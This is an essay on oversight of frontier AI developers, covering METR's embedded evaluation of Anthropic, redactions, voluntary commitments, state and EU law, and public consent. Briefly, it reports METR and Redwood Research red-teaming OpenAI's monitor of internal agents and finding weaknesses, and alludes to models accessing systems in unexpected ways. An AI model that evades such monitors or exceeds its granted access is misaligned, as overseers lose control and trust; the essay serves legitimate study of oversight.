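Employees may know about undocumented problems, but speaking up can cost them money. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened departing staff in its exit agreements with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. It dropped the threat after the news site Vox revealed it. California now forbids large developers to retaliate against employees who work on catastrophic risks and report a serious danger, but this protection doesn't cover an engineer on another team who discovers the same problem.

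### Inspectors who stay

Embedded evaluators are meant to overcome the limits of a short visit. Anthropic explains in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that they can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it, talk to staff directly and check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments.

Amodei cites banking as a precedent. American regulators keep teams of examiners at the largest banks all year, where they read internal papers, question managers and can require changes. But examiners don't always prevent large losses. Dozens of federal examiners were working at JPMorgan Chase in 2012 when its traders lost about $6 billion in the "London Whale" affair. Continuous access gives inspectors the chance to see a problem, but they still have to recognise it and be willing to object.

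METR also lacks the examiners' legal powers. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because it has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke any authority it has, and its people would not count as independent by the standards of accountancy. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

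These are serious objections to treating METR as a regulator. But METR can tell the public what it concluded, whereas bank examiners, who can force changes, must usually keep their findings confidential. Since METR lacks that power, its influence depends almost entirely on what it is allowed to publish and whether anyone acts on it.

Six METR employees now have company equipment and desks at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasised that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions, while EconoTimes emphasised that it could require redactions. Both are right, so METR can announce that a risk is high even if Anthropic removes the evidence readers need to judge whether METR is correct.

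Evaluators differ in who funds them. METR took no money from Anthropic for the assessment it published in November, though it did accept free use of the company's models. Accenture, a consulting firm, is less clearly independent because Anthropic funds its work directly. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic wants pooled or government money to pay for such work eventually, but says that neither source exists yet.

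A month later, Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. A billion-dollar programme paid for by Anthropic is hard to reconcile with that, even if Accenture is large enough to survive without it. Accenture may still find real faults, but with so much business at stake it might describe them gently, and the public would have no way of knowing.

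Outside access also creates a security risk, because anyone who wants a company's secrets can try to steal them from its evaluator. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its systems. In March, somebody stole a key that gave access to public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's infrastructure and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both attacks as near-misses and spent more on security.

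### METR's early reviews

METR had been checking Anthropic's written arguments for a year before its staff began working inside the company. The first check was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which examined Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own. Anthropic shared unredacted drafts with METR.

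Outside reviewers can catch mistakes that a developer misses. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) later reviewed the report and found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

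METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone. A reader who checked only whether METR endorsed the conclusion would have missed that Anthropic's argument for it was inadequate. The company planned to revise the report in response, and a reviewer without formal powers can hope for little more.

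### The finding on acceleration

Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held some fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They neither asked for nor got a chance to try the unreleased models.

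| What METR estimated | Best estimate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| How fast Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times | 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR |
| How fast their scores on a combined benchmark index are rising, compared with before October 2025 | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 from errors in the scores, 1.1 to 2.9 from other choices in the analysis |
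| The same, when the analysis includes other developers' models | 1.4 times | Open to two interpretations |
| Share of the acceleration due to AI | About 80% | A subjective judgement |

The gap between 1.9 and 1.4 might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. It might instead mean that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR was confident that a faster increase in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

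It is unclear from the figures whether AI's own contribution had reached the doubling in Anthropic's threshold for automated research. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI supplies 80% of the increase, progress without AI would have been 1.2 times the old rate, so AI would have made research about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. The same calculation gives 1.2 if progress is 1.3 times as fast as before, and 2.1, just above the threshold, if it is three times as fast.

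Researchers gave much higher estimates in informal polls on the company's messaging system, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR gave this little weight. A researcher who sets up ten experiments in the time it used to take to set up one may still have to wait for a training run, and all ten may fail. This is a good argument for outside assessment, since by METR's estimate both the staff who felt 12 times faster and an executive who denied any speed-up would have been wrong.

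### Two versions of the August report

METR also compared the private version of Anthropic's August risk report with the public one. In the public version, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it estimated a factor just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

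METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from the private data and suggested that "roughly 2" would have told readers more than "less than 2". The public wording was not false, and Anthropic had reasons to think it accurate. But a factor of 2 was Anthropic's own warning threshold, and the public version gave readers no hint that the company considered it plausible that it had passed that threshold. Nobody outside Anthropic would have discovered this if METR had not seen both versions.

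### What Anthropic removed

For the November assessment, METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material. Anthropic removed evidence, including measures of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, so readers must take a good deal on trust. METR considered this far from ideal.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster. Anyone who wants AI development to slow down should take that argument seriously, but it doesn't justify withholding the evidence from a regulator bound by secrecy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was willing to accept the redactions in order to get a report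 at all, and endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena the full version.

Besides controlling the wording, Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data, though METR got more access than it had expected. Midway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capability research. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so the cancellation isn't evidence of a bad result. But it matters for pacing, because setting a minimum share of computing power for safety research would depend on that measurement.

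METR disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. An evaluator that depends on companies for access has a reason to soften its criticism, even if it takes no money from them.

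OpenAI, like Anthropic, has let METR examine its internal systems. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found weaknesses in the version in use up to July 21. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the working system, but METR has not verified the fixes.

### The record on voluntary promises

American companies have made promises of this kind to the White House before. Seven of them agreed to a list of voluntary commitments in July 2023, the White House (2023) added eight more companies that September, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models before release, protecting their weights and publishing reports on the models' capabilities. The journalists O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that some of the commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the companies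 or hold them accountable.

Two years later, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

The method measures disclosure, so a company that guarded its model weights well but never said so would have scored zero. Some secrecy about security is sensible, but a company that wants credit for keeping a promise has to give people a way to check, and most had not done so.

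At the Seoul summit in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit the following February. Twenty companies eventually signed, and twelve had published a framework by the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded those twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A framework that combined the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 52%. Almost none of the frameworks set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or named a capability at which development would stop.

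OpenAI's 83% on one scale is compatible with the low scores on the other because the studies measure different things. A company can publish everything it promised and still have a policy that a nuclear plant engineer would consider vague. The criteria may also be too demanding for a field in which, as Cotra says, the science of measuring loss of control has barely begun.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader. For the December 2025 edition, eight experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public information and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, and Google DeepMind got a C. Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies got a D or D−. No company got higher than a D for preparing for existential risks. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and any choice of indicators depends on a judgment about what matters, so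 the ranking is more useful than the letter grades.

Individual cases show how promises fail in practice:

- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety report about three weeks later. It explained that the first release was experimental. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused it of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied.
- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report. A spokesperson said the model was not at the frontier and did not need one.
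- xAI missed its own deadline of May 2025 for a final safety framework, and in July released Grok 4 with no safety report. It published both documents in August.
- OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to controlling superintelligence. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team responsible had never received anything close to that, and by then the company had disbanded it.
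- Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, shortly before the standard first applied to one of its models, so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. In 2026 it gave up its promise to halt alone if its safeguards were inadequate.

Google and OpenAI argued that their promises didn't cover these releases. If a promise covers only "significant" or "frontier" releases, and the company decides which releases those are, it can nearly always interpret the promise so that it has kept it. OpenAI's explanation is not absurd, because GPT-4.1 was less capable than its best models. But whatever Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro, people were using it for three weeks before they could read about its dangers.

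Anthropic said it dropped its promise to halt even if its competitors did not because of competition. Voluntary commitments are therefore likely to be weakest when a race is closest, which is when people would most want to rely on them.

### What is binding now

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main duties | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models, report serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation |
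| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Similar, but with 72 hours to report an incident | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, with the European Commission able to enforce them since August 2026 | For the most capable models, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the weights | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
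| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Detailed steps for meeting the Act's duties, usually including outside evaluation | None of its own |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, with deadlines on December 31 and January 31 | Internal controls, an internal safety team, an outside auditor and board oversight | None |

California's law turns some voluntary promises into legal ones. A large developer that publishes a safety framework has to comply with it, and the state's attorney general can sue if it doesn't. The developer still writes the framework, and can change it as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons within 30 days. Since a specific promise is easier to break than a vague one, the law gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague. A developer must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but it doesn't have to use any.

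California's maximum fine of $1 million is small for these companies. Anthropic expects to invest a thousand times that in evaluation over five years. Under the EU's rules, a company with yearly revenue of $50 billion could face a fine of $1.5 billion. A European regulator could also demand information about a model or restrict its sale.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice get a simpler way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A company that refuses to sign must still comply with the law and find another way to show that it does.

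In the United States, the federal government has so far preferred agreements with AI companies to regulation. When President Trump and six companies signed the Accord in September, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which both made the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

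The Accord had no deadlines until December 3. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance. The controls are meant to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways," according to the White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The Hugging Face incident showed why such controls are needed.

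These dates make the Accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments. In January, reporters can ask each company for the name of its auditor. But the dates don't guarantee that the audits will be any good. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could appoint an auditor on December 31 and meet its own deadline, even if the auditor then spent a year agreeing on what to look at. The companies also choose and hire the auditors.

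The Accord may not stay voluntary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force. Until then, a company that ignores it faces embarrassment and perhaps the president's disapproval. The risk of disapproval gives companies that want government contracts a reason to comply, but only if the president cares whether they do.

### Power to block a release

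None of the American checks described so far lets an outsider block the sale of a dangerous model simply because it failed a test. In June 2026, Amodei proposed changing that with rules based on those for aviation. Developers would have to let qualified outsiders test any model trained with more than a certain amount of computation for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that worsens the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release that posed an unacceptable risk.

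Anthropic published a legislative proposal along these lines, which would also require strong protection of model weights and prompt reports of safety incidents. In 2025 the company had supported laws that required little more than transparency, because it thought nobody yet knew enough to write stricter ones. After Mythos Preview, Amodei concluded that the risks had become clear enough for stricter laws.

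Either a government agency or private firms could do the testing. If private firms did it, the government would authorise them, inspect them and set the standards. Private firms could probably hire experts faster and pay them better. But if developers chose among them, a firm that failed models too often might lose its customers. American aviation regulators took a similar risk when they let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes before regulators grounded it. A regulator could avoid part of this conflict of interest by assigning evaluators to developers and paying the evaluators from a common fee.

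A power to block releases can also be misused. The US government showed in June that it could force Anthropic to withdraw two models within hours, on grounds the company disputed. Amodei wants the power limited to the four dangers, with protection against political favouritism. Even people who want much stricter control of AI would have reason to support such limits, since a government might be tempted to block a model whose answers it found unflattering.

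Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has long argued for international oversight, including a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets safety standards and sends inspectors to nuclear sites. International standards would reduce a company's incentive to move to the most lenient country, but they would take longest to arrange. AI inspectors would also have a less clearly defined target than the agency's inspectors, who know how to identify enriched uranium. Cotra's objection, that researchers have to work out what evidence would show a model is safe before anyone can certify it, applies to any standards body, national or international.

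### Should federal law override the states?

AI companies and their allies in Washington have argued for one national rulebook instead of fifty. A frontier model is the same product in every state, so in practice a developer has to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, and voters in other states have no say in those rules. Conflicting deadlines and definitions also waste safety staff's time. A company may soon have to report the same serious incident to California within 15 days and to New York within three.

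Opponents suspect the real aim is to have no rules. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 took effect three weeks later as planned.

Federal law could instead set a minimum and let states add to it, which is what Amodei now proposes for most areas. Developers would still face some variation between states, but a weak federal law would do less damage because states could make up for it. If Congress sets a maximum, protection depends on how strict it is and how quickly Congress can update it. Amodei warned in June that Congress can take several years to act, during which AI "can go from an amusing toy to the full country of geniuses." States have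 already acted faster than Congress, and a state can amend its law in a single legislative session.

If Congress overrode the state laws before passing a replacement, American developers would lose their legal duty at home to follow their own safety frameworks. The Accord would still call for them to hire an auditor, but it does not require them to follow the auditor's recommendations.

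## What does careful development ask of the public?

If advanced AI carries even a small risk of killing everyone, a few companies are taking that risk on behalf of about eight billion people, and almost nobody has asked them to. Audits can check whether a company keeps its safety promises, and laws can force it to keep them, but neither gives it permission to endanger other people. Advocates of caution want the public to have a real say, and they ask particular groups, from AI researchers to voters, to help bring that about.

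### The argument from consent

According to the argument from consent, people exposed to a grave risk from technology should have a say in whether anyone takes that risk, just as a surgeon needs the patient's permission to operate.

The argument fails if it requires everyone's permission. Every driver puts pedestrians at some risk, and nobody could drive if each pedestrian had a veto. In 2003 the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a weaker condition, that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving roughly meets this condition, since most people endangered by cars also benefit from them, and elected legislators set the speed limits. AI may not meet it, because nobody knows how widely its benefits will spread, and most of the people at risk have had no influence over the rules.

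One objection is that societies do not put ordinary technologies, such as electricity or the internet, to a vote. Dean Ball, a former White House staffer who now works at OpenAI, told the interviewer Wiblin that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", responding to what people want.

But governments do require permission in advance for new drugs, aircraft and nuclear power stations, under laws that elected legislators passed. Occasionally the public votes directly, as in 1978, when Austrians narrowly rejected nuclear power in a referendum and a finished power station at Zwentendorf never opened. Butterick's *Extinction-level capitalism* quotes the political theorist Langdon Winner's argument that inventions resemble laws, because they set a framework for public life that can last for generations. Once people have invested in a technology and built their habits around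 it, they have little freedom to choose differently. Reacting afterwards works well enough if society can recover from the first serious mistake. The objection therefore shows that the public need not approve every model, but it doesn't show that the public can safely wait to judge the most dangerous ones.

A harder objection is that most people know too little about AI to judge it. Voters can badly misjudge technical risks. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany's government responded to public alarm by closing nuclear plants early. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the phase-out was causing about 1,100 additional deaths a year, mainly from air pollution as power stations burned more coal.

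Expertise helps people estimate how likely a catastrophe is, but it doesn't settle how much risk is worth taking for a chance of much longer life. In Bostrom's models, the answer varies with a person's age. Ordinary people can also learn a good deal when they have a reason to. From late 2016, 99 randomly chosen members of Ireland's Citizens' Assembly spent five weekends hearing from doctors, lawyers and campaigners about abortion, and recommended making it legal. In a 2018 referendum, 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. Abortion is more of a moral question than a technical one, so this is only indirect evidence about AI, but how much risk to accept is largely a moral question too.

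National votes would still leave out most of the people at risk. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so even a unanimous American vote would not provide the consent of the other 96%.

### Should company heads set the pace?

Some of the people who make these decisions doubt that they should. In a television interview in November 2025, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei who had elected him and Sam Altman. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied. He said he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and a few people were making such decisions (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*).

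Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, thinks Amodei is sincere but that good intentions are not enough. Karpf argues that Amodei's concern comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he was not worried enough to delay selling shares in Anthropic. Karpf also believes that all the proposals in Amodei's September essay would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way.

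Karpf's main example is the proposal for embedded evaluators. Inspectors can work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose large fines. Karpf expects evaluators without that backing to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He also predicted that evaluators on modest salaries would apply for jobs at the company they were assessing. Anthropic's job offer to a METR assessor suggests that this was a reasonable worry.

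Karpf wrote before Amodei outlined a federal law that would let the government block training and releases. That outline weakens the charge that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, but it doesn't address Karpf's complaint that companies should not design their own regulation. A company's proposal may be good, but legislators should ask what it leaves out. For example, Karpf mentions a suggestion by Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that the commission could enforce existing law more aggressively and hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause.

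Similar complaints come from both left and right. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* contrasts Amodei and Altman's praise for democracy with the race their companies are running. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* objects to letting one insider's predictions of disaster shape policy, and calls for broader deliberation.

### What do people want?

The best-known figure comes from a 2025 Future of Life Institute poll. Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work for the institute, cite it as showing that 64% of Americans oppose developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The 64% includes people who chose the answer that nobody should ever develop it.

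Several polls in the autumn of 2026 asked the public about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. Quinnipiac University Poll, in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gave people four options for what AI companies should do. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports on a poll for a new group founded by Alex Bores, a New York politician who championed the state's AI safety law. Two more polls, reported in *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (Common Dreams, 2026) and *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026), asked about superintelligence.

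| Poll | People asked | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, September 29 to October 5, 2025 | 2,000 US adults | When anyone should develop superhuman AI | 64% not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |
| Common Dreams, published September 10, 2026 | US voters | The Sanders and Casar bill to pause AI and ban superintelligence | 68% in favour |
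| Poll for Bores's group, September 2026 | 1,502 registered voters | The speed of AI | Half say too fast |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28, 2026 | 2,140 US adults | The speed of AI development in the US | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac, published September 30, 2026 | US adults | What AI companies in the US should do, from four options | 30% stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
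| Mousicos, published October 30, 2026 | US voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | More than half opposed |

The two figures of 64% match by coincidence. A person can think AI is moving too fast without wanting to ban anything.

Poll results depend heavily on the options offered. In the Quinnipiac poll, only 30% of respondents wanted companies to stop, but respondents could also choose slowing down, and 77% chose one or the other. Someone asked to support or oppose a bill has no such middle option, and may support it because the alternative seems to be doing nothing. That could explain how 68% of voters can back a bill that includes a permanent ban, so the polls agree more than they first appear to. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

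Differences in wording also make it difficult to measure how public concern has changed. In a 2023 YouGov poll that Roussel and colleagues cite, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction. In September 2026, Quinnipiac found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Concern has probably risen, but some of the difference may come from Quinnipiac's softer wording, because something can threaten survival without ending it.

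In the same Quinnipiac poll, 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". This doesn't show that people would make sacrifices, because most already want AI to slow down. A stricter poll question would include a downside they would feel, such as a later cure for cancer or a Chinese lead. In the AP-NORC survey, about eight in ten adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. Slightly fewer than half felt the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). American executives who justify racing by the need to beat China are therefore appealing to a goal that the public ranks below human control.

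Many people hold these views, but not very strongly. AI came last when the poll for Bores's group asked voters how much they cared about 13 issues. Many may also worry more about people misusing AI than about rogue AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. Many also don't know whom to trust on AI. In the AP-NORC survey, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle it well, and in the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

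### What has public oversight achieved?

The elections of November 2026 gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress. According to an analysis in the newsletter Transformer, AI did not seem to have decided many votes outside some local races, but the result made strong AI legislation much more likely. Such a law would still need President Trump's signature. AI companies and their investors spend heavily on elections. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safety rules and opposes groups backed by OpenAI's investors, according to Rogelberg. Bores, one of the AI industry's main targets, lost his race for Congress.

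Voters have had a more direct effect on data centres. On November 3 they decided 41 local measures in 10 states, by CNBC's count, and Political Wire reported that they sided against data centres in nearly all of them. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents mostly cite electricity bills, water and air pollution. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 57% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community and 77% worried about electricity costs.

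Such votes can keep a data centre out of a town, but the company can build elsewhere and train the same model there. Even a local refusal may not last. Fortune's Sharon Goldman reported in May 2026 that a Michigan farm town had voted down a giant data centre for OpenAI and Oracle, and that construction began weeks later. The November results show that people who rank AI low on a list of issues will vote against it when it affects their own bills, but they are not a verdict on transformative AI.

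Legislative hearings have produced more statements than laws. In May 2023, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models, but Congress did not create a licence. Two years later, he told senators that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous". The hearings put both positions on record, but they could achieve more if committees demanded documents. The law firm WilmerHale expects the new Congress to hold hearings and issue subpoenas. Congress could use those subpoenas to obtain the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment.

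In a citizens' assembly, randomly chosen people study a question and make recommendations. Belgium held one on AI in 2024. Sixty people met over three weekends and sent the government nine nonbinding messages about how Europe should handle the technology. Ireland's assembly had far more influence because parliament took up its recommendations and put the question to a referendum.

AI companies have also asked the public how their models should behave. The best-documented case is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, published in 2023. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a list of principles that the model uses to criticise and improve its own answers. The project let members of the public write one, in four steps:

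1. About 1,000 American adults, chosen to reflect the population by age, sex, income and region, voted online on proposed rules for an AI chatbot. They could also add their own.
2. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Software sorted them into two groups with different patterns of opinion.
3. The researchers kept statements that both groups supported, merged similar ones and rewrote them as principles.
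4. They trained one small model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's own, and compared the two.

The two constitutions overlapped by about half. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on helping people with disabilities. The model trained on it did as well as the model trained on the other constitution on tests of language and mathematics, and showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3.

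The public therefore had a real but very small influence on the product. The project showed that a company can train a model on principles chosen by the public without making it less capable. But Anthropic chose the question and decided what to do with the answers. Participants could say how a chatbot should talk to people, but not whether the company should build a more powerful one, or how soon. OpenAI's 2025 survey of about 1,000 people worldwide had similar limits, although it led OpenAI to change some of its rules for model behaviour.

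### What do advocates ask of particular groups?

Advocates ask the most of AI company employees, because they know things outsiders do not. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to support open criticism and to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks. They also asked companies to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who go public after other channels have failed. Some AI company employees now have legal protection in California.

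Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, went further and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that the companies might be racing towards catastrophe. Julie Steele, a safety employee at OpenAI, agreed that a slowdown was necessary. Within days, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was open to slowing down, according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026).

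It is hard to know how much of this Coxon caused. Altman had already talked in July about the need to slow down, just after the "Pacing the Frontier" statement appeared. Another Anthropic safety researcher, Mrinank Sharma, had resigned in February with the warning that "the world is in peril", and the companies carried on as before. A resignation probably has more effect when colleagues who stay say the same thing. But someone who has left cannot object to the next decision.

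The evidence is better for employees who act together. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, and Google let the contract lapse. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within days. Employees clearly have power over AI companies, but at OpenAI they used it to overrule the board, which was responsible for keeping the company to its mission.

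Advocates want scientists to say publicly what they think the risks are and to refuse work they consider too dangerous. Biologists set a precedent in 1974, when Paul Berg and others asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. Researchers largely complied until attendees at the Asilomar conference agreed on safety rules the following year. But those biologists worked mostly in publicly funded laboratories and had no investors waiting for a product. Journalists can compare companies' promises with what they do, and this can change their behavior. OpenAI stopped threatening to take departing employees' shares after Vox exposed the practice.

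The case for relying on customers is much weaker. Amodei told Fortune that businesses value "trust and reliability", but customers can judge only the reliability they experience, not the small chance that a model still in the laboratory will cause a catastrophe. Investors can ask questions that customers cannot, and they can file shareholder proposals. In 2024, a proposal that Apple report on its use of AI won more than a third of the votes, but failed. AI stocks fell when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, so many investors seem to want the opposite of what advocates ask.

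Advocates ask voters to contact their representatives and to treat AI as a voting issue. The data-centre measures show that voters can get results on local questions that are put to a ballot. There is little evidence yet that they can do the same for frontier development, which is not on any ballot and which most voters consider less important than other issues.

### Should people ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI?

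Voters could also lose influence because people choose to give it up. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported on November 25 that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars. They argue that once the evidence shows machines drive more safely, people who insist on driving cause avoidable deaths, and that refusing to let AI decide would do the same if it could cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person.

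Leaders of rival companies rejected the idea, at first without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Altman said people should have agency over the future, and that losing all control would be "a terrible sales pitch" even in exchange for a cure for cancer. Elon Musk has long predicted, without recommending it, that superintelligence would leave humans "like pet Labradors."

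Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". In February he had told The New York Times that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", but he had also said that in many cases humans should stay in charge even if they decided less well. According to Castro, he accused Axios of confusing letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a drug. Axios stood by its story. Amodei also accused rivals of using slogans about human control while building much the same products. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with him.

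The executives' stated positions hardly differ. They all say that humans should stay in control, while selling systems that take over more and more work. But handing over enough tasks could amount to handing over government, without anyone deciding to. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that even incremental progress in AI can have this effect, because voting and consumer choice become weaker ways of controlling the economy and the state as AI replaces human labour and thought. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within five to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science well enough to know what is happening.

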